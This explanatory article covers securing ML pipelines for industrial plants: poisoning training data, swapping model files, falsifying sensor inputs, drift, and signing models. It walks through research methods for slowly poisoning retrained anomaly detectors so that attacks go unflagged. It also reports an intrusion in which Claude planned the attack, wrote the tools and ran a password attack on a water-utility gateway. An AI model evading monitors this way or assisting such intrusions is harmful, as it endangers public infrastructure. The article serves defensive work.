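# Security checks and anomaly detection in ModelOps pipelines for industrial AI

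## What ModelOps is, and what threatens AI in a plant

ModelOps, short for model operationalization, is the set of tools and rules an organisation uses to build, approve, deploy, monitor and retire its models. In industry, many of those models work on physical processes, such as predicting when a pump will fail or recommending how much chemical to add to drinking water. An industrial AI system consists of such a model, its data feeds and its software. Security checks in the ModelOps pipeline protect the data and the model file on their way into the plant. Anomaly detection monitors the readings that reach the running model and flags those that look unlike normal operation, whether a broken sensor or an intruder produced them.

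### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards institute NIST, treats OT separately from office computing because of its performance, reliability and safety requirements. For example, a crashed burner controller can hurt someone.

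The main device in OT is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors in a fixed cycle. Operators monitor and control PLCs from screens called human-machine interfaces, usually through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. The plant's database, called the historian, stores the sensor readings over time. Machine-learning projects in a plant tend to start there because models can learn from those records.

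Engineers commonly arrange all this in the Purdue Model, whose levels run from 0, the physical process, to 5, the company's business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at different levels and treats levels 4 and 5 together.

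| Level | What sits there | An example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Sensor readings that train a predictive model |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | A small pre-trained model on the controller that spots abnormal readings |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA and operator screens | A model that looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
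| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians, production management systems | A model that predicts maintenance needs from historian data |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Business IT | A language model or AI agent that helps to organise work |

Predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Timescales also differ by level. In *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models*, Schindler, Binder and colleagues (2025) describe a closely related standard, ISA-95, in which business planning works in months while sensors and actuators work in seconds or milliseconds. A one-second security check could therefore stall a machine at the lowest levels, though it would go unnoticed at the highest.

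The harm a model can do depends more on whether it advises or acts than on its level. An advising model gives a person a recommendation they can reject, while an acting model changes a setpoint or a control program itself. For example, a level 1 model that only flags odd vibrations advises, and a level 3 optimiser that writes setpoints to the PLCs acts. CISA calls these passive and active systems, and urges caution with active ones because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. The human check on an advising model is weaker than it sounds, though. In the same guidance, CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills people need when it fails, and an operator who has accepted a hundred good recommendations probably won't study the next one closely.

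### From the historian to the control room and back

ModelOps, as the research firm Gartner defines it in *Artificial Intelligence Model Operationalization (ModelOps)*, covers the governance and full life cycle of every kind of AI and decision model, including hand-written rules, optimisation and agents. MLOps (machine learning operations), the term most technical papers use, covers only machine-learning models. The wider term fits a plant better because a learned model may recommend a dose while a hand-written rule caps it, and someone who quietly raises the cap can do as much damage as someone who tampers with the model.

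In an invented example, a water-treatment works draws from a river and adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy and harder to disinfect, while too much wastes money and can leave chemical in the supply. Every 30 seconds, a model takes readings from 40 sensors, including flow, temperature, acidity and cloudiness at several points, and displays a recommended dose on the operator's screen. When the recommendation changes enough to matter, the operator enters the new dose and a PLC adjusts the pump. The model makes 2,880 recommendations a day from 115,200 readings.

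The works starts with the data in its historian, which holds several years of readings, the doses that operators chose, and how clear the water came out. At the rate the model runs, one year of data is just over a million rows. Engineers fill gaps, remove duplicates and decide which stretches count as normal running. They then train a model on those rows and test it on months left out of training. Schindler and colleagues separate writing the training code from packaging it as an automatic pipeline, which can repeat the same training on new data without anyone rebuilding it by hand.

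The trained model is a file, stored in the model registry with a record of the data, code and settings used to produce it. The registry holds the approved versions from which the plant deploys, so the team can go back to the last good one if a new version performs badly. Release, the step from the registry into the plant, usually has a gate, which is a check that data or a model must pass before moving on. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, describes a release gate that combines automated performance tests with manual reviews.

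Serving means running the approved model on live readings. At the hypothetical waterworks, the model runs on a level 3 server beside the historian; a model that had to respond faster would run on a controller near the machine. Monitoring compares each recommendation with the result, here the clarity of the water some hours later, and logs inputs and outputs so that staff can investigate problems. New data, a code change or a scheduled date triggers retraining, which runs the pipeline again and adds a new version to the registry. Retraining also creates a security risk, because a false reading that enters the historian in March can affect the model by June.

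### Why plants update slowly

Internet companies update their models often, sometimes while customers are using them, and learn from what goes wrong. Schindler and colleagues explain why this practice does not carry over to operational technology (OT).

Timing is one obstacle. A PLC repeats its cycle at fixed intervals, and even a slight delay can damage machines or endanger people, but the time a model takes to compute an answer tends to vary. The dosing model has 30 seconds to spare, while a model inside a motor's control loop may have a few thousandths of a second.

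Plants also run day and night. A web service can update one server while the others carry the load, but many plants have a single line, and stopping it halts production or, in a water works, interrupts supply. Controllers and edge devices have much less computing power than ordinary servers. Much of the equipment is also old, and CISA notes that older equipment often lacks standardised data formats, so even collecting a model's inputs can take custom work.

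A new model also needs safety approval. Industrial engineering proceeds in fixed stages, and the model must fit the site's existing cybersecurity and quality rules. Testing in live production is routine elsewhere but usually not possible in a plant, so the team needs an isolated copy that imitates the plant closely enough for useful tests. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards.

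Slow deployment leaves time to check a model's security before it goes into service. But a model with a known flaw may stay in service until the next maintenance shutdown, while the process drifts further from the model's training data.

### Four ways to attack the dosing model

An attacker who wants the hypothetical plant to dose wrongly could start by tampering with its historical data, model file, live readings or server. From the control room, each attack can look much like an accidental fault.

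An attacker with write access to the historian can alter old records so that low doses during storms seem to have produced clear water. The change has no effect until the next retraining, when the model learns from the false records and begins to underdose in bad weather, perhaps months after the attacker has left. Corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called poisoning. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that researchers have studied poisoning less than attacks on a running model. Training data can also be corrupted without an attacker, for example when a cloudiness probe reads low for three weeks before anyone cleans it.

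The model file is a more direct target. An attacker who can write to the registry, or intercept a file on its way to the server, can substitute a model that gives the same recommendations as the approved one except under conditions the attacker chooses. Ordinary tests would probably miss it. Attackers have already done something similar with PLC programs. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US bodies, describes a malicious project file, the package that holds a controller's program, which intruders loaded onto a PLC at one US site. The file kept the logic that the rest of the process needed, but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. Similar tampering could be much harder to find in a model file, because nobody can read a neural network's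 weights line by line as an engineer reads a control program. The wrong model can also be deployed by accident, for example when an engineer mistakenly installs last year's version.

An attacker can falsify sensor values without touching the data store or the model. The attacker changes readings somewhere between the sensor and the model, and a sound model then computes a bad dose from them. Engineers call a reading altered for this purpose an adversarial input. The attacker need not control all 40 sensors. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* cites work by Zizzo and colleagues in which control of only some variables was enough to manipulate a detector, which scores inputs and raises an alarm above a threshold. It also cites Erba and colleagues, who showed that realistic manipulation has to respect physics, which makes the attack harder. If the falsified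 inflow rises while the tank level stays flat, the two readings contradict each other, and a detector can use that contradiction. An attacker may also trigger alarms on purpose. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older paper from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that deliberate false alarms can desensitise the people who answer them. A fouled or frozen sensor, a common fault in any plant, can also produce false readings without any attack.

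A compromised server lets an attacker carry out most of the other attacks at once. Whoever controls the machine that trains or serves the dosing model can alter its inputs, replace its file, change its recommendation before it reaches the screen and edit the logs afterwards. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes two examples from outside industry. In IBM research, attackers with valid credentials could poison training data and exploit production pipelines on widely used machine-learning platforms. In the ShadowRay incident, real attackers took advantage of weak authentication to seize computing resources and extract data. In a plant, a botched software update or an overloaded server might look like such an attack.

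Drift is a lasting change in the process or its data that makes a model less accurate. It can happen without a fault or an attacker. For example, if the works starts taking part of its water from a new reservoir, the recommendations can get worse even though every sensor is accurate and the model file is authentic. The model was not trained on data from water like this.

Telling these causes apart matters because the remedies conflict. Retraining on recent data corrects drift, but if someone has been falsifying the readings, retraining builds the attack into the model. If a probe is dirty, a technician needs to clean it, and retraining would fit the model to the probe's faulty readings.

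### The guidance of December 2025

The closest thing to an official position on this subject is the guidance CISA published on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and it has four principles.

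The first is to understand AI, which includes training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. The second is to consider whether AI suits the particular process and whether an established technology would do the job. The third is to establish governance and assurance, which includes defining responsibilities and testing a model on non-production equipment before using it in the live process. The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafe practices. Operators should log a model's inputs and outputs, know what a safe state is, and be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

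The guidance favors designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in. At the invented works, the historian would send copies of its readings to the model's server. An intruder on that server would find no open path to the PLCs and so could not drive the pump. The intruder could still mislead the operator, whose screen would show the model's recommendation.

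The document is unusually firm about language models. Because AI can fabricate plausible but false answers, it warns that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This warning would cover a chatbot that decided when to shut off the chlorine. It does not rule out the dosing model, which is a predictive model, but the broader concern that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone still applies.

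The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. It recommends that operators set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems and compare the false alarms they expect with how often real problems occur, but each operator has to work out the figures. Operators can't simply take them from current international AI standards, which, according to the guidance, mostly address IT.

### What attackers have done so far

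The best-documented intrusion involving both commercial AI models and a water plant took place in Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped to investigate, describes how an unknown attacker broke into Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In January the attacker entered the office IT network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing and refining the tools, one of which was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

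The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the network, Claude found a server running a vNode gateway, software that passes data between plant systems and office IT, and assessed it as a valuable target. It read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of default and utility-specific passwords, and ran an automated password attack on the login page. The attack failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the control systems.

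Dragos concludes that the techniques were public and that the models supplied no new way to attack industrial equipment. The models did make the attack faster, and they identified a plant gateway for an attacker who had no meaningful knowledge of OT. Dragos was assessing the models of early 2026, and attackers now have stronger ones. On 5 December 2026, the FBI said that AI-powered campaigns with little human involvement had been under way since at least October, with critical infrastructure among the targets, according to the Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

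The gateway also matters for model security because a dosing model would get its inputs from a server like this one, which collects plant data and passes it to office systems. If the password attack had worked, the intruder might have been able to falsify those inputs without touching a PLC.

Attacks that reach machinery directly target the controllers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes how an intruder at an Israeli food producer forced refrigeration valves open and flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide, destroying them. In the campaign the FBI describes, the intruders used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to PLCs that their owners had left open to the internet. They falsified the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. In July 2026, an attack on more than 30 Minnesota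 water systems took one town's plant offline, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Officials had not determined who was responsible. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns of attackers who use AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers.

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe an attacker poisoning, replacing or deceiving a plant's own machine-learning model. Help Net Security describes the nearest case, fast16, a sabotage program with components from 2005 that spread through Windows networks and corrupted the results of engineering simulations. Some of its triggers fired only in calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, and the engineers saw distorted numbers with no sign of a fault. Fast16 attacked hand-written simulation software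 rather than a learned model, but a swapped dosing model would work in much the same way, giving correct outputs nearly all the time and wrong ones when accuracy matters most.

The lack of known attacks on industrial AI models is weak evidence that the models are safe. Physical attacks of any kind are rare; TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security vendor Waterfall's count of 57 worldwide in 2025. Few plants log enough to tell a tampered model from a drifting one, so an attack on a model could easily be recorded as poor performance. Attackers have also had little reason to target models while PLCs exposed to the internet accept connections from ordinary vendor software, which is a more direct route.

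## Checking the data that trains and retrains a model

The dosing model's training data is a year of historian rows, exported to the machine where engineers build models. The works can require the data to pass several checks on the way. Most of these checks will catch accidental errors far more often than attacks.

### From export to training set

The pipeline should first authenticate the source, accepting rows only from the works' own historian, over a connection on which both ends prove their identity, and through an account that can read records but not change them. CISA tells operators to know where they keep the data that trains their models and to manage who can view or modify it, including vendors with remote access. In its example of a model that predicts generator failures, the owner must protect the pooled data in transit and at rest and log every access or change. Authentication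 proves only where a row came from, so if someone has tampered with the cloudiness probe, its false readings still reach the historian through the proper channels and pass this check.

Next, the engineers align the timestamps. Sensors report at different rates, and the clocks on old controllers drift. A dose takes hours to show its effect, so the pipeline has to pair each dose with the clarity of the water it treated. Mistakes here are easy to miss. For example, an incident log might use local time, an hour ahead of the historian's clock, and record a pump fault from 14:00 to 16:00. An engineer who deletes the historian's rows from 14:00 to 16:00 leaves the first hour of the fault in the training set and deletes an hour of good data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* lists misaligned event windows, missing labels and careless merging of exports among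 the ways that attack records get into a "normal" archive.

Schema tests check the form of the data, such as whether it has 40 columns with the expected names and units, numeric values where required, and no duplicate timestamps. Range tests compare each value with what is physically possible. They catch a pH of 19, a negative flow in a one-way pipe, or a temperature that has stayed the same to the last decimal place for two days. They do not catch false readings that fall within the normal range.

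The engineers then remove the periods that the logbook marks as faults, maintenance or attacks. How much to remove depends on the model. A detector that learns normal operation should not be trained on pump faults, but the dosing model needs storm data, even though it is rare and untidy, because a good dose matters most during storms. Removing too much data can make predictions worse. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes a model trained at Uddeholm, a Swedish steelmaker, to predict the lowest pressure a furnace's vacuum pump would reach. The pipeline scores each window of data for anomalous, missing and out-of-range values and for its distance from a reference distribution, then drops windows that score below a cut-off. On a scale of 0 to 100, a cut-off of 25 gave the best predictions. At 90 the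 filter removed about 47% of the data, and the predictions got markedly worse.

The team saves the cleaned data as a fixed, numbered version and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single value in the file. They should also hash the raw export and store both hashes where an intruder on the data server cannot reach them. An auditor can later rerun the cleaning steps on the raw export and confirm that they produce the same file. A hash cannot reveal changes made before the team computed it, so it will not expose false records already in the historian.

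The last check is sign-off by a process engineer. Nobody can read a million rows of 40 columns, so the engineer needs a summary that shows which periods the team dropped and why, how the ranges differ from those of the last dataset, and how clear the water was at each dose. Someone who has run the works through a few wet autumns would probably question a plot showing clear water from low doses during storms, the pattern that poisoned records would show. CISA also considers operators' expertise necessary here, partly because safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in data.

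### What a wrong label does to a detector

Plants have plenty of data from normal operation but few recorded attacks, so engineers commonly train detectors on normal data alone. Such a detector learns the region where normal readings fall and flags anything outside it. If that region is wrong, the training data contains no abnormal examples to correct it.

An anomaly detector may score each reading by its distance from the closest readings in its training data. If someone falsifies a tank's level sensor so that it shows a flat level while water pours in, and nobody logs the incident, the falsified readings enter the training set as normal. When the same combination of flat level and inflow occurs again, the detector finds a nearly identical training reading, computes a distance close to zero and raises no alarm.

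Mislabelled rows can also make the detection threshold too high. Engineers often set it just above the highest score that normal data produces. If that data includes a fault labelled as normal, the threshold rises above the fault's score, and the detector becomes less sensitive to every other kind of anomaly too.

### Measuring the damage on a water-treatment testbed

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a scaled-down plant that purifies water in six stages, each with its own PLC. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes its widely used dataset, which holds 51 sensor and actuator signals recorded every second over seven days of normal running and four days that contain 36 attacks. Each attack is meant to cause a physical effect, such as making a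 tank overflow by reporting a low water level.

Researchers usually score detectors on SWaT with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall reduces it. For example, a detector that flags 80% of attack samples (recall) and is right about 98% of the samples it flags (precision) scores 0.88.

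In August 2026, researchers at Ontario Tech University in Canada used SWaT to measure how much bad training data harms anomaly detection. For *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, they trained 11 detectors on normal data and then contaminated that data in three ways. Random injection added rows picked at random from the attack periods and treated them as normal. Similarity-targeted injection did the same with the attack rows closest to the average normal row. Feature noise put small random errors into existing normal rows.

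The team added contamination equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. For detectors that judge one row at a time, 1% is roughly 2,770 rows, or 46 minutes of readings. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. In each run, they set the detector's threshold on clean data with correctly labelled attacks, then tested it on other clean data.

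| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training data | Attack samples missed, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network rebuilds 30 consecutive readings; large errors are suspicious | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded its neighbourhood is, compared with its neighbours' | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Spread of the angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
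| Autoencoder | A neural network rebuilds a single reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Whether it falls outside a boundary drawn around the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error when a few combinations of sensors stand in for all of them | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How rare each sensor's value is, taken separately | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
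| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from the main clusters of training data | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre computed without the outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The LSTM autoencoder was the best detector on clean data, but its score fell from 0.88 to 0.44 when 1% of randomly chosen attack rows leaked into the training data. With the same leak, scores fell to 0.40 for the local outlier factor, 0.34 for nearest neighbours and 0.31 for angle-based detection. In their worst runs, these three scored about 0.2. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.22, because 12% of the samples belonged to attacks.

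PCA and the one-class SVM never lost more than 0.07, probably because they summarise the whole training set, so a few thousand unusual rows among hundreds of thousands have little effect, whereas a neighbour-based detector compares each reading with individual rows, so a few bad ones nearby are enough to cause errors. The isolation forest lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attack samples to begin with. Similarity-targeted injection generally did less harm at low doses, but its effect on the neighbour-based detectors became severe at 10%. Feature noise had little effect on any of the detectors.

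On these numbers, a plant should choose the LSTM autoencoder over PCA only if it is confident that its data is clean. The LSTM scores 0.07 higher on clean data but at least 0.33 lower at 1% random injection. If the chance of that much contamination is higher than about one in six, PCA has the better expected score.

That calculation holds for one dataset from one small testbed, and the experiment's design may bias its results in either direction. The clean calibration data probably makes the losses look too small. A plant that let an unnoticed fault into its training data has most likely let it into the data it uses to set thresholds too, and few plants have labelled attacks to calibrate on. On the other hand, the researchers split the rows at random for most detectors, so the leaked rows and the test rows came from the same attacks, sometimes a second apart. This may overstate the losses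 for detectors that remember individual rows. The test is closer to a plant logging an incident as normal and then suffering the same incident again than to a plant facing a new attack.

The contamination also did not target any detector's particular weakness. The paper cites earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors, so PCA's good result here is evidence of how it handles sloppy data, but little evidence of how it would handle a skilled attacker. The noise result is also narrow, because the researchers tested random errors of one size. A dirty probe that reads low for three weeks makes the same error every time, and at the invented works those three weeks would be 5.8% of a year's rows.

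### Poisoning through retraining

A plant cannot avoid the problem by training once on carefully checked data, because processes drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite work on two SWaT datasets recorded at different times, which differed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer. Many plants would therefore like to retrain automatically on the latest process data. But that lets anyone who can falsify a sensor's readings put false data into the training set without tampering with the historian.

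Kravchik and colleagues designed an attack to get around the safeguard of retraining a detector only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker controls one level sensor and wants eventually to report a nearly empty tank when it is full, so that the PLC keeps filling it. Sending that reading immediately would set off the detector, so the attacker computes a false signal partway between the normal one and the target, tries it on a copy of the detector, and shrinks the step until the copy raises no alarm. The plant records the false signal and, because it raised no alarm, retrains the detector on it. The updated detector tolerates slightly abnormal levels, and the attacker repeats the process with a signal closer to the target.

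In February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* reported that an autoencoder trained on data from the SWaT testbed resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. By December, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai had found nearly the opposite. When the detector examined two readings at a time, they could hide all seven attacks they tried, using between 1 and 11 falsified stretches of signal. When it examined 30 readings at a time, they hid six of the seven and needed between 5 and 39 stretches. They had no access to the testbed, so they altered recordings, which do not respond to false readings as a plant would.

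In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues addressed that objection by attacking a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that control engineers use as a standard benchmark. The controllers responded to each false reading by moving valves, which disturbed other signals and could set off the detector or shut the plant down too early, so the team had to train one extra model to predict the plant's reaction and another to predict shutdowns. Poisoning then worked for all four attacks they tried. Before poisoning, the attacks raised 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts. After between 4 and 11 stretches of falsified data, three raised none, and the other raised 71 immediately before the shutdown, too late to help.

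This attacker knew nearly everything, including the detector's design and retraining schedule, and had a simulator to practise on. In tests on artificial signals, poisoned data computed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 trials against a different kind of neural network, although it weakened that network's response by a comparable amount. So secrecy about the detector helps, at least for a while. The attack required modelling skill in 2022, but that is a weaker barrier now that intruders use AI models to write their tools, as the one in the Mexican water utility did.

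Later work has examined how to train a model when the data may already be bad. In *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee look for provable guarantees for such training, but in "smart living" systems rather than factories. The Ontario Tech study tested the usual case, in which engineers train offline on exported records.

### Limiting what one update can do

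How much an attacker gains from each retraining depends on how much past data the detector uses. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) shows this for a simple detector that flags any new point farther than a fixed radius from the average of its training points. The attacker's best strategy is to keep sending points just inside the radius, in the direction the attacker wants the average to move.

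Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker wants to move the average by five radii. If the detector keeps all its data, each new point moves the average less than the one before, and the attacker needs about 147,000 false points. If it keeps only 1,000 points' worth of data, each false point moves the average by a thousandth of a radius, so about 5,000 are enough. But a detector that keeps all its data adapts just as slowly to real changes in the process.

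Kloft and Laskov also showed that capping the attacker's share of the data strictly limits the shift. The web traffic they studied has a natural cap because the attacker sends only some of the requests, but a tampered sensor supplies all of its own readings. A plant can create a cap by freezing a reference set that an engineer has reviewed and mixing it with recent data in a fixed proportion at every retraining run. For the averaging detector, if a share *v* of each training set is new and every new point is false, the average can never move more than *v* ÷ (1 − *v*) radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit is a quarter of a radius with 20% new data and a whole radius with 50%. The formula will not hold exactly for a neural network, but reviewed data should limit the shift in a similar way. The reference set goes out of date, so an engineer has to renew it now and then, with the same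 checks as the original export.

The plant can also refuse any update that moves a threshold or a sensor's expected range by more than a set amount. Kloft and Laskov's analysis supports stopping updates when the false-positive rate (the share of normal samples that the detector flags) passes a limit, because a detector that an attacker has shifted starts to flag more normal samples.

Comparing each new detector with the previous one can also show whether it has become less sensitive to attacks. In the simulated chemical plant, poisoning cut the alerts for one attack from 276 to none. Replaying a recording of a similar attack through every new version would have revealed the loss. The comparison should go back to the last version that a person reviewed, because small losses add up. A detector that loses 2% of its sensitivity every week looks fine in each weekly comparison but has lost about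 40% after six months. This test covers only the attacks in the plant's library of recorded attacks, so the library should also include simulated ones.

The easiest defence is to delay new data. If it is held for 30 days before it can enter a training set, technicians have time to calibrate probes, laboratories can return results on water samples, and someone may notice that an incident went unlogged. At the invented works, this would have kept out the three weeks of low readings from the dirty probe. However, the delay also keeps the model a month behind the process.

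Kravchik and colleagues also measured some defences inside the detector. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on SWaT they could cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining longer stretches of data also helped, and lowered F1 across all the SWaT attacks only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. They also ran two detectors together, one using 2 readings and the other 22, and let either raise the alarm. On artificial signals, the attacker then needed 62 falsified stretches to hide a large change, compared with 8 and 5 when each detector ran alone.

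### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining is meant to improve accuracy. At Uddeholm, Bayram and colleagues found that the more often their model adapted, the better it predicted, and the complete system did 12% better than a model that never changed. The system retrains when a statistical test shows that recent data has drifted from a reference, and it saves each version so that engineers can trace what happened. But it also updates the reference after a drift, so someone who falsified the readings slowly could shift both the reference and the model. The evaluation covered accuracy, filtering and speed, but did not include falsified data.

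An attacker can also exploit drift-triggered retraining by faking the drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning. Scattered false records do not trigger a false drift alarm but can spoil the model's adaptation to a real change. A coherent set of false records that imitates a new operating state can trigger unnecessary retraining or stop the model from following a real change.

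The retraining schedule also limits how fast an attacker can poison the detector. In Kravchik and colleagues' method, the detector has to retrain after each falsified stretch of data before the attacker can push the next one further. The 4 to 11 stretches that worked on the simulated chemical plant would take less than two weeks with nightly retraining and four to eleven months with monthly retraining. Over months, the researchers note, ordinary drift can undo the poisoning and a human operator is more likely to notice it.

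Frequent retraining is easier to justify for the dosing model than for a detector. Engineers can check every dosing recommendation within hours by measuring the clarity of the treated water, and they can confirm the result with a laboratory sample that doesn't rely on the online sensors. A detector that can no longer detect a particular attack shows no sign of the problem until that attack happens. The works might reasonably retrain the dosing model every month on delayed data, and the detector only two or three times a year, after an engineer has reviewed what changed. If there is a run of false alarms between scheduled retrainings, the engineers can retrain the detector early once they have confirmed that the new reservoir is the cause.

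## Signing, tracing and verifying the model file

Checks on the training data cannot stop someone from altering the finished model file on its way from the training machine, through the registry, to the server that computes the dose.

### Files that can run code

Some model formats can run code as soon as the file is opened. The most common is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function that Python can reach. Opening a pickle file from a stranger is therefore much like running their program. At the works, that program would run beside the historian with the same access as the dosing software.

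*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contain pickle files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the file formats of five widely used machine-learning frameworks, which differ in how much a file can contain.

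| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (PyTorch, scikit-learn) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of computations, plus weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive | A text description of the network, plus weights and sometimes Python code | "Safe mode" blocks untrusted code, but has had flaws |
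| ONNX | A graph built from a fixed set of operations, plus weights | The fixed set restricts what a file can do |
| XGBoost JSON | Decision trees written out as text | The file stores no executable code |
| SafeTensors | Weights only | The file stores no executable code |

A restrictive format reduces the risk but does not remove it. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in tools advertised as loading models securely, and each let a crafted model file run arbitrary code. Some bypassed Keras's safe mode.

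The dosing model takes 40 numbers and returns one, so the works does not need an expressive format. It could save decision trees as XGBoost text, or a small neural network in SafeTensors. SafeTensors does not store the network's structure, so the engineers would have to define it in their own code, but they can at least read and review that code.

File scanners look for dangerous code, mostly by comparing the functions that a file calls with a list of forbidden ones. They catch carelessly written malware. Kellas and colleagues got two malicious models past two leading scanners, one by calling functions missing from the lists and the other by reaching a forbidden function indirectly. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a harmless language model with more than a million downloads, and the researchers had to read the library's source code to confirm that the model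 was safe.

Restricted loaders permit only approved functions. In the PickleBall study, PyTorch's restricted loader could not load at least one model in 15.4% of 1,426 pickle-only repositories, and some library developers switch it off. PickleBall, the tool developed in the study, generates a separate list of permitted functions for each library. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. A plant that trains its own models can avoid most of these problems by setting its model registry to accept only one restrictive format.

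### Altered weights

None of these tools can detect whether someone has changed the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, points out in the foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that nobody can read the weights for signs of tampering, so users discover a malicious model only by running it. Comparing the file with last month's version doesn't help, because legitimate retraining also changes nearly every weight in a neural network.

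Tests can also miss such a model, but the plant can use digital signatures to establish with near certainty that the file on the server is identical to the one its engineers trained, tested and approved.

### Signing, step by step

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, while anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot make one.

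The dosing model is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it might hold the order of the 40 sensors, the upper and lower dose limits, and the average and spread that the software uses to rescale each sensor's readings. These other files matter as much as the weights. If an intruder raises the stored average for cloudiness, the rescaled cloudiness readings come out too low, and the model underdoses even though its weights are unchanged.

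The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists each hash beside its file's name, and signs the whole list once. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, works this way. It keeps the list and signature in a separate file, so signing leaves the model unchanged.

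To verify the model, a program hashes the files again, compares the results with the signed list of hashes, and checks the list's signature with the public key. It should also reject any file that is not on the list. It must then check who signed, because anyone can generate a key pair and put a valid signature on a malicious model. To do this, the program needs the plant's own public key, or the name of the expected signer, and must reject all others.

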